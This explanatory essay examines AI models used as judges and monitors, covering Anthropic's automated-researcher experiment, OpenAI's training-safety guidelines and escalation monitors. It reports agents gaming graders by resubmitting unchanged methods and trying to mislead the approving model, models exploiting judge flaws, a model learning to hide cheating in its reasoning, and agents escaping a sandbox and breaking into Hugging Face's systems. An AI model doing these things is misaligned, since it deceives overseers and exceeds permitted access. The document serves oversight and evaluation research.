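A second judge may not reveal the problem. If it has the same blind spots as the first, the two will agree on every output. If it still catches 80% of unsafe outputs, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, the two will disagree on about 2% of outputs. Perfect agreement is therefore the worse result here. A developer could easily present it as validation, but that would be circular because both judges make the same mistakes about which outputs are unsafe. Detecting those mistakes takes a different kind of evidence, such as human labels, a program that tests the answer, or what happens after release.

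In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) find related problems throughout. Benchmark scores, training rewards and safety metrics can all improve while the quality they are meant to measure remains uncertain. They connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also warn that using models to evaluate other models' evaluations adds uncertainty unless people or real tasks provide a check.

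Many published comparisons do not report how uncertain their scores are. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their survey is evidence that the problem recurs in many settings, but it does not combine the studies into an overall estimate of how often the problem leads to a bad release decision.

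### Who graded Anthropic's automated researchers?

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe an experiment at Anthropic in which models did much of the research and checking. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults, including deception and flattery, out of smaller models. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault, and the agents tried to raise the combined score.

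| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Devise a training method and write its code | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Approve the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Score the trained model | Fixed rules, a model judge or transcript grading, depending on the benchmark |
| Confirm suspected cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Test the selected method | Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations |

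The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Some of this improvement may be luck, because each figure is the best of many noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points, the best would score about eight points above average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they compare the agents' results with those of human researchers.

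For each fault, they also hid one benchmark from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method that scored highest on the visible ones beat the untrained model. This is much better evidence than the visible scores, because the agents could not train towards the hidden benchmarks. But it doesn't rule out errors shared by the model judges behind different benchmarks.

The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck, which directly selects for the judge's errors. In eight, it tried to mislead the model that approved the code. The monitors may have missed some cases, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may not hold for future models.

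In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, whereas the main experiment used Petri as a separate final test. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence of safe behaviour outside the audit.

Anthropic also uses its own models as raters for its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. If those models tend to overstate Claude's role, the index will be too high. The company could estimate that error by having people rate a random sample of the same work.

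### OpenAI's rules for training

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a long-running model had failed in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations did not capture. Employees discovered the failures during limited internal use, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and monitoring. A model can therefore pass every existing test and still fail in ways nobody has thought to test.

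On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries.

The guidelines also advise against giving automated graders access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a grader penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model might learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Monitors outside the reward process would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

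Developers have found this rule hard to keep. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders could see the models' reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become less informative. Redwood Research, which is independent of both companies, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

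卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that the guidelines also require a second team member to write a dissent looking for holes in each safety case, and allow every senior reviewer to veto the training run. The dissent will help only if its writer can see more than the judges' summaries. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. If that model had served as a judge, its errors could have affected the training of other models.

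OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage from research to public release, and several layers of protection, so that no single layer is essential. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. For example, isolating a model from the internet works whether or not an AI judge notices bad behaviour.

OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi reports that four organisations, including METR, signed agreements on 16 November to assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less access than employees, although OpenAI's chief executive had promised them the same access. Outside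 assessors can end the reliance on models to validate other models only if they can choose what to examine.

### The case for using imperfect judges

People cannot read everything that AI systems now produce. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are dangerous. A judge catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so it flags about 206. People who read those 206 will find about six dangerous outputs, compared with an average of 0.2 if they read 206 chosen at random. Almost all of the judge's flags are wrong, but they help reviewers find about 30 times as many dangerous outputs for the same amount of reading.

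Monitoring everything with models is also affordable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Having people read the same material would cost far more.

Human reviewers are fallible too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the models on their panel agreed with expert graders in medicine and science about as closely as human graders agree with one another in similar work. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who checked a model's answers online became more confident even in the wrong ones. Replacing model judges with human reviewers would therefore lead to different errors, and far fewer cases would be reviewed.

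The case for using an AI judge is strongest when the judge chooses what people should read next. It is weaker when the verdict is final, and weaker still when the verdict is also a training reward, because the judge's errors then become more common as training continues.

### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Human labels are the most direct check on a judge, but they have to cover outputs that weren't used to adjust it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that was adjusted until it agreed with people on 80% of 15 cases. On the full set of 54, it agreed with them on 51.9%. If the 54 included the original 15, the judge agreed with people on only about 41% of the new cases. The 80% measured how well the judge fitted the cases used to adjust it.

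The labels should also cover outputs that the judge passed. If people check a random sample of 300 of these and find nothing unsafe, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of passed outputs are unsafe. In the earlier example, where the flags fell by 80% and the real problem by 25%, such a sample would contain about seven unsafe outputs, enough to show that the drop in flags overstated the improvement. This works only if the people checking can recognise an unsafe output.

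Held-out judges, which play no part in training, can reveal when training has gone too far. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the held-out panel's had peaked. But a held-out judge loses its value if developers repeatedly choose the version it scores highest, because they then select for its errors too.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training, but not to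 check whether the rubric leaves out something important.

Published error rates help most when they cover the mistakes an agent is likely to find. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a developer relying on a single accuracy figure would have chosen the wrong judge, while exposure predicted which flaw the model exploited first. Fixing that flaw may not be enough. In four further runs, the researchers used a rule to block one kind of flawed response, and each time the model exploited another kind. A developer therefore has to measure the judge's errors again after each repair.

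Escalation passes doubtful cases to someone with more time or authority. In OpenAI's system, models investigate suspicious activity and alert a human team to likely violations. According to Help Net Security, the team is expected to pause the activity if it cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Without this default, an overworked reviewer who did nothing would let the activity continue.

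Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two results for this system. OpenAI replayed the record of a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, when a model in training reached the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

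The September case is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring in response to the July incident and already knew what the replay contained. Neither case shows how many incidents the monitors miss. OpenAI could estimate that by staging harmless violations without telling the response team and counting how many reach a person in time.
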